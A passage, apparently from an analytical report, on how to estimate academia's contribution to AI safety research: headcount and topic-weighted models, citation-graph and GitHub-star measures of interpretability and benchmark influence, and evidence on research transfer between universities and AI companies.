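Even 43 people is not a trivial contribution to a field of 100. On a loose reading, Shlegeris's estimate supports Leech's main claim that academia's contribution is at least of the same order as the dedicated field's. But Leech's illustrative inputs put academia's contribution at five times the dedicated field's, while Shlegeris's estimate puts it at less than half.

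Other commenters had little more evidence. One, Vojta, thought research might be only 10% less useful when its author has never heard of existential risk from AI, but would not have been too surprised by 98%. Among 2,520 academics, those losses would leave the equivalent of between 50 and 2,268 dedicated people. If the loss is as high as 98%, Vojta argued, persuading academics to care about the problem would produce huge gains.

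Interpretability is a useful test of the discount because people both inside and outside universities have worked on it. In the debate over *The role of academia in AI Safety*, one participant proposed that the dedicated field should define problems and leave academics to solve them. A critic replied that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a network's internal computations in detail, had been well defined for at least two years, yet Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI and Anthropic had made a disproportionate share of the progress. The other side pointed out that academia had produced SHAP and LIME, two popular methods for estimating how much each input contributed to a prediction.

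SHAP and LIME count in academia's favour only if they help with catastrophic risk, and the radiology commenter complained that the most popular explanation methods do not reveal how models work. The dispute over academic productivity is therefore partly about relevance. The critic's example also ranks companies above universities, which is a different comparison from one between people who aim to reduce catastrophic risk and people who do not.

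### Limits of counting people

Leech chose headcount because it is relatively easy to measure, but acknowledged that intellectual impact does not grow in proportion to it. The choice favours the larger group. If a field's output grew with the square root of its size, 2,520 academics would produce about 5 times as much as 100 dedicated researchers, not 25 times, and the two groups would contribute about the same after the 80% discount. In reply to the critics, Leech wrote that the model could be extremely useful if somebody replaced headcount with any proxy for productivity on the real problem.

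One reader proposed separating work that improves the general area, through tools, theory and good practice, from work that solves the problem itself. General progress helps at first, but as a field grows it branches into more topics, and less of the new work is relevant to any particular problem. On this view, past academic research may have helped a lot while the next thousand papers help little. Leech's model applies the same discount to past and future work, so it would overstate the value of expanding the field. Leech agreed that it would be good to split up the problem but worried that the model already had too many adjustable parts.

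Another objection was that safety may require several things at once. If a safe system needs both the right goals and robustness to unusual inputs, a thousand extra robustness researchers cannot make up for a shortage of people working on goals. Adding up headcounts treats the two groups as interchangeable. Leech replied that the model was never meant to imply that dedicated safety work is unnecessary.

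Leech's formula doesn't subtract the harm that research can do. None of its inputs can be negative, so a method that makes AI slightly safer and much more powerful adds to the total. A commenter argued that nearly all of the dedicated field's work advances safety more than capabilities, while most mainstream work is neutral or advances capabilities more. Leech had not thought much about possible harms from academic alignment work, but suggested that it might crowd out long-term research.

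Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours accepted the central point but noted that most problems get indirect help from neighbouring fields. Another commenter gave the example of animal welfare, which nobody would call well covered just because many academics study animals. AI safety becomes less neglected relative to other causes only if it gets more of this help than most. Leech replied that the absolute amount still matters to people in the field, who need to know whether thousands of capable researchers are about to join them. Leech did not think the model changed AI safety's priority, since the field remained tiny compared with investment in capabilities.

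### Weighting research time by topic

Later models replaced the single relevance share with a weight for each topic. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023) describes a model that researchers built for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, to compare ways of bringing people into the field. It measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years. Each year equals 2,000 hours of present-day work by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant as adversarial robustness.

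For each participant in a programme, the model calculates

Q = e × a × ∫ h(t) r(t) p(t) d(t) s(t) dt

over 60 years. Here e is the weight for the type of researcher, a is ability relative to the average in machine learning, h is the amount of time spent on research, r is the relevance of the topic, p is productivity relative to the person's peak, d is a discount for work done later, and s is the chance that the person is still in AI. The benefit of a programme is the difference between Q with it and Q without it.

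The main weights are:

| Item | Weight |
|---|---|
| Topics the Center considers of limited relevance | 0 |
| Adversarial robustness | 1 |
| Trojans (hidden triggers planted in a model) | 10 |
| Power aversion (getting AI systems to avoid seeking power) | 100 |
| Research scientist | 1 |
| Professor | 10 |
| Research engineer or PhD student | 0.1 |

The weight for power aversion comes from the Center's companion model of programmes for professional researchers. The topic weights are the Center's own judgements. Its staff and people who run such programmes supplied other inputs, often after "a short moment of thought". The modellers called their assumptions first-pass guesses.

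Suppose a grant pays a scientist with ten times the average ability to spend a year on trojans instead of a topic with a weight of zero. Multiplying the scientist's ability by the relevance weight of 10 for trojans gives 100 research years, and small adjustments for timing and productivity reduce this to 84. If trojans were only as relevant as adversarial robustness, the same grant would produce 8.4 research years.

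The Center's staff based their estimate of the topic mix for one NeurIPS workshop on the views of people involved in it. Those people thought that, without the workshop, about 3% of the submitting teams' papers would be on topics with a weight of 100, 30% on topics weighted 10, another 30% on topics weighted 1, and most of the rest on topics weighted 0.1. These shares give an average weight of about 6.3, nearly half of which comes from the top 3% of papers. The Center's own calculation gave an average of 3.41, so it must have used more than these rounded shares. A reader objected that outsiders could not tell where the practitioners' numbers came from. Staff agreed that surveying participants before and after a programme would be better.

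The modellers also tested which inputs affected the results. Large changes to costs, job prospects and the weights for types of researcher shifted most results by less than a factor of about three, but switching between two plausible views on topic relevance could shift them by a factor of 1,000. The 20% annual discount for later work also had a large effect. The estimated benefit of the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for high school students, fell from 3,100 research years to 43 once the model allowed for this discount, productivity and people leaving AI.

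Topic weights address one weakness of Leech's model, which counts a hundred researchers on adversarial robustness the same as a hundred on power aversion. But the weights are only relative. They rate a year of research on trojans at ten times a year on adversarial robustness, without showing whether research on adversarial robustness reduces catastrophic risk at all.

### What the models can settle

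Multiplying guesses also multiplies their errors. In the illustrative example of 504 people, suppose that SL, the sum C × CS + S, and the fraction left after the discount each have a 90% chance of being within a factor of three of their true values. If the errors are independent and symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the product is uncertain by a factor of 3^√3, or about 6.7, and the 90% range runs from about 75 to 3,400 people. The average is about 980, almost twice the middle estimate, because a few very high outcomes pull it up. Leech warned readers not to trust the model's averages for this reason.

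The errors are probably correlated. Somebody who thinks present systems have little in common with AGI will choose a low SL and a large discount, while an optimist will do the reverse. If all three guesses were off by a factor of three in the same direction, the result could be as low as 19 or as high as 13,600.

A model this uncertain can still show which input determines the answer to a practical question. In the example, academia matches a dedicated field of 100 people when SL is about 4%, given the 80% discount. Varying the number of academics within Leech's range doesn't change which group contributes more, so refining that number would be wasted effort. A funder considering a grant can likewise vary each input over its plausible range and spend money on measuring only those that would change the decision.

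The models cannot measure whether research transfers, because Leech's formula counts relevant work in full even if no frontier developer ever uses it. SR also cannot replace the forward transfer rate, because that rate can include papers whose relevance nobody recognised when they appeared.

One could estimate SL by judging each paper in a random sample of short-term safety papers. If 12 out of 300 seemed relevant to long-term safety, the estimate would be 4%, with a 95% range of about 2% to 7% from sampling error alone. Finding good judges is harder. Language models judge relevance to catastrophe poorly, according to the 2026 conference count, and experts who rate research areas disagree with each other, which a larger sample would not fix.

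## What citation graphs can and cannot show

Citations provide evidence of influence without relying on guesses about future AI systems. Researchers who use a result usually cite the paper that reported it, and databases such as Semantic Scholar record these links across more than 200 million publications. The fullest attempt to measure one field's influence on another from these records is *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam et al., 2024), which examines how much interpretability research has affected natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language.

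The study covers language research published from 2018 to 2023, not frontier safety practice. But it tests a criticism also made in AI safety, that interpretability rarely changes how anyone builds a model.

### Building and labelling the graph

A citation graph treats each paper as a point and each citation as a link between two points. Mosbach and colleagues built theirs in four steps:

1. They collected the papers that ACL and EMNLP, the two leading NLP conferences, published from 2018 to 2023.
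2. They used Semantic Scholar to add every paper that cited these papers and every paper that these papers cited. The result was a graph of 185,384 papers and 786,376 citations.
3. They obtained the conferences' own subject labels, called tracks, and merged them into 27. The interpretability and analysis track had 477 papers.
4. They trained a classifier to predict the track of every other paper from its title and abstract. Some tracks were too hard to predict, so they kept the 11 that worked best and put the rest under "Other".

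The interpretability track includes work on what happens inside a model, but also any paper meant to deepen understanding of how language systems behave, including their limitations and robustness.

The classifier had an F1 score of 0.61, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines precision, the share of papers given a label that fit it, with recall, the share of papers fitting a label that were given it. The score was low partly because many papers would fit in more than one track.

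The researchers also tested how well the classifier recognised interpretability papers. It identified 82 of the 105 (78.1%) that survey respondents had named as influences on their work. On another 556 papers, which two of the researchers had checked by hand, its accuracy was 87.8%. A classifier that never answered "interpretability" would have scored 91%, because the researchers counted 506 of those papers as outside interpretability. Every paper the classifier labelled as interpretability was labelled correctly, but it found only 42% of the interpretability papers.

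Mosbach and colleagues argue that their positive results are conservative because the classifier misses so many interpretability papers. This is true of the total number of citations to interpretability, but not of the share that comes from outside the field, because each missed paper can be counted as coming from outside. If 37% of citations came from inside the field and the classifier recognised 42% of the papers making them, the measured shares would be 16% from inside and 84% from outside.

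A second count used only ACL and EMNLP papers, whose actual tracks were known. Those papers cited interpretability work 2,283 times, and 846 of the citations (37%) came from interpretability papers. The safer figure to use for citations from outside interpretability is therefore 63%.

### Citation success and centrality

A few famous papers can dominate a field's average citation count. The citation success index avoids this by comparing papers in pairs. It is the chance that a random paper from group A has more citations than a random paper from group B published in the same year:

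CSI(A, B) = (pairs in which A's paper has more citations) / (all pairs).

Suppose three papers in group A have 2, 5 and 30 citations, and three in group B have 1, 4 and 500. Group B has a higher average (168 against 12), but if each paper in A is compared with each paper in B, the A paper has more citations in five of the nine pairs, so the index is 56%. An index of 50% would mean that neither group had an advantage.

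In 2023, interpretability papers had an index of 57.1% against machine translation papers. Only the ethics and large language model tracks had a higher index. The advantage over translation is modest, since a translation paper would do at least as well in about 43% of pairs.

Outside interest in interpretability also varied a lot by subject. Among citations between ACL and EMNLP papers, interpretability received 11.2% of the references in the large language model track but only 1.3% of those in sentiment analysis, which deals with detecting opinions in text. Interpretability drew about the same share of its citations from other tracks as the average track did.

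Betweenness centrality measures how often a paper connects other papers. If a paper on reasoning cites an interpretability paper, which in turn cites a paper on translation, the interpretability paper may lie on the shortest path between the other two. For a paper v, the measure adds up

(shortest paths from s to t that pass through v) / (all shortest paths from s to t)

over every pair of other papers s and t, and the total is usually divided by the number of pairs. The median for interpretability papers was 1.23 × 10⁻⁷, second only to the large language model track at 1.95 × 10⁻⁷. The values are tiny because any one paper lies on very few of the paths in a large graph.

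Centrality had a correlation of only 0.33 with citation counts, so it adds some information. But it counts a path through a passing mention as much as a path through a method that the citing researchers relied on. It measures a paper's position in the literature and can't show what would be missing if the paper had not been written.

A few papers can provide most of the connections between two fields. *Mind the Gap!* (2025) examined 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics from twelve conferences and found two inward-looking communities. Removing a few of the authors or papers that linked them made the communities much more separate. A field can therefore be well connected overall while most of its papers have few links outside it.

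### What the citations are for

Semantic Scholar labels each citation by whether the citing paper appears to cite the work for background, to use a method or to compare results. It also marks a citation as highly influential when the cited work seems to matter a great deal to the citing paper.

The leading interpretability papers received background citations most often, then methods citations, then comparisons of results. The most cited papers from other tracks received mostly methods citations, which is unsurprising because many of them introduced popular datasets and models.

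Mosbach and colleagues then found 456 papers outside interpretability research that at least one of the ten most cited interpretability papers had strongly influenced, and read their titles and abstracts. Over 33% of the 456 papers proposed new methods. Some were methods for choosing the examples in a prompt that show a model what to do, and these built on an analysis of why such examples help. Others were methods for reducing bias that cited datasets for measuring stereotypes.

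These papers show that interpretability sometimes contributes to better methods, but not how often. The researchers picked the 456 papers because they showed strong influence, and the ten papers that influenced them amount to only about 2% of the interpretability track's size. The broad definition of interpretability also matters, because it includes stereotype datasets, which can be useful for measuring a model's biases without explaining anything about its internal workings.

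Interpretability research looks less influential when one starts from the most successful work outside the field. Of the 50 most cited papers from other tracks, 22 showed a strong influence from at least one interpretability paper and 28 showed none. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that the most influential work in NLP acknowledges interpretability findings but is probably not driven by them.

The two results are compatible because they measure different things. The 456 papers show what followed from a field's most successful work, which is part of what a forward transfer rate requires. The 50 papers are closer to a measure of backward dependence. If the influence labels are right, interpretability mattered to 44% of the most cited outside papers. That figure applies to academic NLP, and interpretability work can strongly influence a paper without the paper depending on it.

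### What researchers said about their own work

The same study surveyed 138 people in NLP between March and June 2024, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. Nearly all respondents (133) considered interpretability important. Respondents tended to agree that NLP would have progressed more slowly over the previous five years without it, but not that progress would have been impossible.

Respondents who worked on interpretability, read more about it than about other topics or regularly used its concepts rated its effect on progress lower than other respondents did. They may know the field better. Mosbach and colleagues also suggest that insiders judge the field by its average paper, while outsiders mostly see its best-known work. If so, insiders' opinions are a better guide to the forward transfer rate, which counts every paper equally. Outsiders' opinions could still be a fair guide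 to backward dependence, since a few excellent papers may supply most of what other people use.

The survey also found influence that citations could easily miss. Among people who did not work on interpretability, 65% said it had changed their understanding of what models can and cannot do, and 60% said it had given them research ideas. Only nine of the 138 reported no influence on their work. An engineer who reads that models fail in a certain way may design a better test without citing anything.

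In the survey, 31% of respondents said interpretability was not important for engineering large language models, the subject closest to what frontier developers do. This was the highest share for any of the five subjects. By contrast, 72% considered interpretability very important for work on bias and other social effects, and 63% for work on reasoning and factual accuracy.

These answers come mainly from academics. The respondents included 57 doctoral students, 27 industry researchers and one practitioner who was not a researcher. The survey had no question about whether the respondents in industry worked for frontier developers. People who like interpretability may also have been more willing to take part.

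### Later studies of interpretability

The 2024 study called its findings "a very positive view" of the field, but Marius Mosbach and Mor Geva, who co-wrote it, have since helped write a less favourable account of the same results. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) describes interpretability's influence as mainly conceptual, because most citations do not credit it with changes to training, model design or evaluation. The two papers differ mostly on what should count as impact, since changing how researchers think is valuable but does not by itself change a safeguard.

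According to Orgad and colleagues, one obstacle is that researchers can publish a new method without showing that it helps anyone. Another is that simpler techniques often work as well or better. On one benchmark, for example, prompting and further training often beat interpretability methods at steering a model's behaviour. Even at a 2025 workshop on making interpretability useful in practice, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who judged the work insufficiently actionable.

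Most interpretability methods need a model's weights and internal signals, which frontier developers usually keep private, so university researchers cannot test their methods on the models that matter most for catastrophic risk. Company staff may run these tests without publishing the results. A lack of published demonstrations on frontier models is therefore weak evidence that developers don't use a method.

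Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) started from papers at ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR, which the 2024 study did not do. In *Position*, they used a language model to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers that these conferences published in 2023 and 2024. They checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88%. They found that 77% of the papers proposed new methods but only 11% included a user study. They also argue that explanations rarely affect real workflows. New methods, like those in a third of the 456 papers, are therefore not good evidence of practical use.

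Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 people with direct experience of explainability methods. About 71% reported using feature attribution, the family of methods that includes SHAP and LIME. Only 18% of the papers were about feature attribution, while 31% were about methods that explain a model in terms of concepts. Practitioners may therefore rely on older research, but a sample of 34 is too small to establish this. More than half said they chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, while 29% cited rigorous research behind it. But about three quarters said the methods had been at least moderately helpful, so the claim about workflows seems a little too strong.

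### Citations compared with the use of code

Much machine learning research comes with code, and records of who uses the code could be a better sign of adoption than citations. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two measures for safety research. It identified 31 benchmarks, or standard tests, for jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucination (a model's tendency to make things up) released between November 2022 and November 2024, and compared them with 382 other papers on the same topics.

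There is no central record of which benchmarks people run, so Chu and colleagues used citations and GitHub stars as proxies. Users of GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, can star a project to bookmark it or show approval. Citations per day and stars per day had a rank correlation of 0.47, where 1 would mean that both put the benchmarks in the same order. The two measures are clearly related, but neither can reliably replace the other.

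They also give different answers about whether benchmarks are more popular than other safety papers. Chu and colleagues report the comparison as Cliff's delta (δ), the chance that a benchmark beats a random other paper minus the chance that it loses. If ties count as half a win, this converts to the citation success index:

CSI = (1 + δ) / 2.

For stars, δ was 0.347 in favour of benchmarks, which gives an index of 67%. For citations, δ was 0.130, or about 57%, and with only 31 benchmarks this difference could easily be due to chance. Benchmarks also averaged fewer citations than other papers, 30.6 compared with 47.8. An analyst could call the benchmarks more popular, about equally popular or less popular, depending on the measure.

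Citations partly measure fame. In one study of benchmarks, the h-index of a benchmark's most prominent author had a correlation of 0.73 with the benchmark's citation count. (A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each.) Prominent authors may also do better work, and the study could not separate this from the effect of fame. Benchmarks with code that the researchers could get running had more citations than those with no accessible code, but benchmarks with tidier, easier-to-maintain code did not have detectably more. Only 39% of the benchmarks ran without modification.

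Code and citations are linked in other parts of AI too. *Position* (2026), a paper on reproducibility, found that papers with public code at five large AI conferences had, on average, more than twice as many citations as papers without it. *GitScholar* (2026) found that early reactions on GitHub help predict which AI papers will be cited, improving precision by 12 percentage points in the first weeks after publication. Neither result shows that the code causes the citations, since interesting papers may attract both attention on GitHub and citations.

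People can star a project without running its code. Mockus (2026), in *The Reciprocal Impact of Science and Software*, used a stricter measure, the number of other public projects that depend on a piece of software. Across 2,025 scientific software projects, this number had a rank correlation of 0.36 with stars. CIRCL, a code library from Cloudflare, had 150 stars, but 9,459 projects depended on it.

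The correlation with citations was weaker still, at 0.05 when Mockus matched software to papers that named it and 0.13 when he matched it to publications its developers had listed. Mockus warns against reading much into either figure because the links between papers and software are so incomplete. In one test, his data had no software links for 65 papers in which human readers had found mentions of open-source tools. His projects also come from all of science, so the correlation for safety research could be quite different.

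All these records cover only public code, which is a more basic problem for studying frontier safety practice. If a developer copies a university's jailbreak detector into its private systems, the public record shows no new dependency.

A more laborious approach is to read the citing papers and check what they did. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* for LIBERO, a benchmark for robots that follow instructions. They found 1,053 papers that cited or mentioned LIBERO, but could confirm that only 551 reported results on it. Of the 117 papers from March 2026, 79 reported results, and most of the others only cited the benchmark. Counting all 117 as users would have overstated that month's confirmed use by almost half, even though benchmarks are made to be run.

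### Biases and their direction

Background and courtesy citations make transfer look more common than it is. Researchers cite papers to show that they know the literature, to satisfy reviewers or to point out a mistake, and a simple count does not separate these citations from those that reflect influence. Writing style may also affect citation counts. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) compared the most and least cited tenths of NeurIPS papers and found that the most cited were slightly easier to read, with sentences about 1.2 words shorter. That difference is too small to explain much, but it is another reason not to treat citations as a pure measure of usefulness.

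Other biases make transfer look rarer than it is:

- Researchers stop citing ideas that have become standard. Mosbach and colleagues mention earlier work showing that most papers cited in NLP are less than five years old. Adversarial training, for instance, could remain in use long after people stop citing the papers that introduced it.
- People use methods without citing the original paper. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) notes that counts of direct citations miss authors who cite only a software package, as well as those who cite nothing. In a study of 90 biology articles that Mockus reviews, only 31% to 43% of 286 mentions of software were formal citations.
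- Blog posts often fall outside the data. Much of the work on the detailed internal workings of models appears on the Alignment Forum or on Anthropic's website, and Mosbach and colleagues did not collect it. A university result that reaches a developer through such a post may leave no link in the graph.
- Unpublished company work cites nobody, whatever research went into it.
- Databases lose links. For 181 papers on extracting information from tables, *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (2026) found 959 citations between them by reading the reference lists in the PDFs. Semantic Scholar had 809 and OpenAlex only 109. A count based on OpenAlex would have missed nearly nine tenths of the links.

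Citation counts put recent papers at a disadvantage, as do transfer rates. The citation success index compares papers from the same year, so it does not penalise a field for being young. It still cannot show what a recent paper will eventually contribute. Mosbach and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show the impact of current interpretability research.

These biases will not necessarily cancel out. Suppose an analyst counts the papers from one field that developers cite in their safety publications. Let C be that number, p the share of those papers whose results developers actually use, and r the share of all the field's used papers that appear among the citations. Then

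papers used = C × p / r.

The number of papers developers use equals the number they cite, multiplied by the share of cited papers they use (p) and divided by the share of used papers they cite (r). The same correction applies to a classifier with known precision and recall. If developers cite 200 papers, use 20% of them, and cite half of all the papers they use, they use 200 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 80 papers. If they cite only a tenth of the papers they use, the number is 400. If they cite half but use only 5% of what they cite, it is 20. The citation count alone therefore can't determine how many papers developers use, and it is too high whenever p is smaller than r.

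An analyst can estimate p by reading a sample of the citing passages, much as Jiang and colleagues did, though a passage may not show whether the company still uses the method. Estimating r is harder because it requires a list of methods in use compiled independently of citations, for example by interviewing the engineers who built the safeguards.

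## Citations and people moving between universities and AI companies

Mosbach and colleagues counted citations between academic fields. Public evidence that university results reach companies comes from citations, lists of company papers and records of where researchers work.

### Who cites company papers

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington). They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, mostly about language models, from January 2020 to March 2025. They then used a keyword search, followed by a language model, to identify 1,178 of these papers as work on safety or reliability.

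Many papers had authors from several institutions, so the researchers divided the credit by author. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI received credit for half the paper and half its citations. Each author counted towards only one institution, and the eleven institutions in the study took priority over any others the author listed.

| | Papers, by author share | Citations | Citations per paper |
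|---|---|---|---|
| Six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |
| Five companies | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |

These figures cover all the generative AI papers. In safety and reliability alone, the universities published more papers than the companies (438 to 255, counted by author share), but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities.

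Strauss and colleagues found that the citation gap between university and company papers remains after controlling for topic. In their statistical model, a university paper had at most a 2% chance of being among the most cited 1%, compared with around 9% for a company paper. They describe this as a 4.5-fold increase in the odds.

A few famous papers have a large effect on the totals. The dataset is missing OpenAI's paper on training language models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations and only OpenAI authors. Including it would have raised OpenAI's total by almost three quarters.

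### Being read and being used

Citations to company papers do not measure transfer from universities to companies. When a Stanford group cites an Anthropic paper, an idea may have moved from the company to the university. Transfer to companies would show up in the reference lists of company papers, which these totals do not include. The 2026 conference count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, suggests that future work check whether papers from safety organisations cite independent ones, which is a related question.

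People also cite company papers for reasons that have little to do with where an idea began. Anyone who runs an experiment on a company's model will probably cite the paper that introduced it, and many researchers who use PyTorch, a popular programming library, cite Meta's paper on it. Suppose a university group invents a training method and 50 papers cite its work. If a company then applies the method to a well-known model and 1,000 papers cite the result, the company gets about 95% of the citations.

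Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that their counts ignore originality. They suggest that universities often establish the basic concepts that companies later refine, and give neural networks, reinforcement learning and transformers (the design behind today's language models) as examples. The last example is doubtful, since Liang, Zhuang and colleagues credit the transformer to Google in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024).

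Liang and colleagues tried to measure originality separately from attention, using AI conference papers from 1995 to 2020. Papers from 2015 by company-only teams were 74% more likely than those by university-only teams to be among the most cited 10% five years later. But in 2020, university teams' median score for originality, based on how unusual their papers' combinations of references were, was 2.8 times that of company teams.

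This pattern would appear if universities started ideas and companies made them famous, but also if universities produced many odd ideas that companies ignored. Moreover, an unusual mix of references is only a rough sign of a new idea.

### Whom companies cite

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, December 2025) examines outgoing citations as well as incoming ones, so it comes closer to measuring citations in the right direction. It covers about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences, with data ending in 2022. It uses the acknowledgements to sort papers into those with company funding, those with only public or non-profit funding, and those with no funding.

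Funding only roughly indicates who did the work. A company grant may pay for a university project, while company employees may see no need to acknowledge their employer as a funder, which puts their papers in the unfunded group.

Gnewuch and Ruas report that 12% of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. These percentages match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers, so the threshold for high impact differed between groups. It was 570 citations for company-funded papers, 893 for papers with other funding and 380 for unfunded papers. Median citation counts are a fairer comparison and also favour company funding, at 86 for company-funded papers, 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for unfunded papers.

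To measure insularity, the study took the share of company-funded papers' citations that went to other company-funded papers and subtracted the average share across all three groups. Company-funded papers scored about two percentage points, which Gnewuch and Ruas call moderate. The other two groups scored higher.

Company-funded papers also cited slightly newer work. Their references were 4.79 years old on average, compared with 5.03 years for unfunded papers.

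Insular citing can hide the academic source of a method that clearly moved from a university to a company. Suppose a university paper introduces a way to detect jailbreaks, and a company team publishes an adaptation that cites it. Twenty later company papers build on the adaptation, but only four of them also cite the university paper. An analyst counting citations would find five company papers that rest on the university paper, when there are actually 21.

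Following citations back another step would recover the source, along with everything else the adaptation cited. If the adaptation cited 50 works, the analyst would need to read it to find the one that mattered. A preference for recent work makes the problem worse, because the original is always older than the adaptation.

On these figures, company funding adds little to either problem. Two percentage points is two references in a hundred, and three months would rarely push a source out of a reference list. Liang and colleagues give more reason for concern. They found that company teams were more likely to cite other company teams, which they called an "industry bubble". University teams had a weaker preference for citing each other. But the study's data stop in 2020, before most of the safeguards now in use existed.

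### The topics companies publish on

Another approach is to compare what companies and universities work on. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) collected papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI released between January 2022 and July 2024. It included papers that appeared on a company's website or whose first author listed the company as an affiliation, and put each paper in the single category that fitted best.

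| Category | Papers | Share of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous abilities) | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% |
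| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | 0% |

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, grades AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index includes a newer list of research that could plausibly help avert such risks. From 2023 to the end of May 2026, it lists 46 papers from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI and 9 from Meta. The published totals are broken down by year but not by topic, so the 2024 study remains the better basis for a comparison.

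Lists of AI companies' safety research depend heavily on who compiles them. For 2025, the Future of Life Institute counted 38 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* listed 48 outputs. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used titles to classify 378 blog posts and papers from the same companies. It found that safety's share was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI, but cautioned that a post on a company's front page is not equivalent to an entry in a paper index.

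Company publications appear to have grown much more slowly than the academic literature. The three developers' total on the Future of Life Institute's list rose from 22 papers in 2023 to 38 in 2025, while safety papers at the three big machine learning conferences rose from 101 to 744. Growth in the academic literature would therefore by itself lower the number of company citations per conference paper, just as it lowers the forward transfer rate.

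### What a match in topics would prove

The company and academic mixes look similar judged by the conference count, but less so judged by CSET's older map of research. Interpretability makes up 24% of the company papers and 28% of the safety papers in the conference count, and robustness makes up 13% of both. The table below shows how each collection divides among the three areas on CSET's map, leaving out all other topics. For the conference papers, the first column combines alignment training with scalable oversight.

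| Collection | Human feedback or reward learning | Interpretability | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET's map | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Company papers, 2022 to July 2024 | 52% | 32% | 17% |
| Conference papers, 2019–2026 | 39% | 42% | 19% |

Robustness was the largest of the three areas on CSET's map but the smallest among the company papers. Successful transfer could produce this mismatch, because a company that can take a finished method from a university does not need to write its own paper on the subject. A critic might instead conclude that universities spent years on a problem that companies did not care about.

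Secrecy could also make robustness research look like a smaller share of companies' work than it is. Delaney and colleagues point out that interpretability research is relatively safe to publish, whereas attackers could use some robustness research to defeat a company's defences. If companies had published only half of their robustness papers and all their other work, robustness would account for 20 of their 90 papers, or 22% instead of 13%.

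A match would be equally weak evidence of transfer. University and company researchers began studying jailbreaks once chatbots were in wide use, and might have done so without reading each other's work. Students may also choose topics that companies hire for, in which case companies are influencing universities. Company staff also wrote some of the conference papers, so the two collections overlap.

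The topics companies publish on are a poor guide to what their staff work on. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* estimates that more than 500 full-time staff "in some sense" work on adjusting trained models' behaviour by optimising their outputs, mostly in teams that prepare models for release. Yet the three developers publish only a few dozen safety papers a year on all topics.

The gap is widest for filters, which are central to developers' stated defences against misuse. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their dataset, and they left out system cards. A study of references in company papers would therefore provide the least evidence of transfer for filters, where that evidence would be most useful.

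### Joint papers

When a university researcher and a company researcher write a paper together, somebody at the company knows the result. Co-authorship is therefore better evidence than a citation that the research reached the company, though the company may never use the method.

In *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, Yamauchi and Katsurai (2025) looked for papers written jointly by academic and industry researchers among 20,549 articles from two large AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, between 2010 and 2023. They took affiliations directly from the PDFs because databases omit some articles and author details. Academics led most of the collaborations, and the content of the joint papers did not differ significantly from that of other papers.

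Only a small part of safety research is joint work with frontier developers. In the conference count, Google DeepMind staff appear on 107 safety papers, OpenAI staff on 74 and Anthropic staff on 51. Even if no paper was counted for more than one company, these would be about 10% of the roughly 2,300 papers whose full text the compilers could check. For the other 90%, any transfer would have to come through reading, conversation, hiring or somebody else's later paper.

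The rule for assigning papers also matters here. Google DeepMind led only 42 of its 107 papers, so a count by lead author would miss the other 65. Strauss and colleagues divided papers by author and still found "surprisingly little" joint authorship between the companies and universities they studied.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, used co-authorship rather than citations to study the separation between AI safety and AI ethics. They argued that writing a paper together shows direct collaboration and full engagement with a colleague's research agenda, whereas citations are noisier and run in only one direction.

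They built a network linking researchers who had written a paper together, and 83.1% of the links joined people in the same category. Only 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher were connected through at most five links, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random.

They found that a few people connect the two communities, but nearly all of this concentration comes from the general shape of the network. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest paths between the communities, and the figure was still 86.4% with shuffled labels.

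The same method could measure the distance between universities and frontier developers if the labels recorded employers instead of subjects. It would still miss what Roytburg and Miller call passive influence, as when, for example, an engineer reads a paper and builds its method into a monitor without working with the paper's authors.

### Hiring and fellowships

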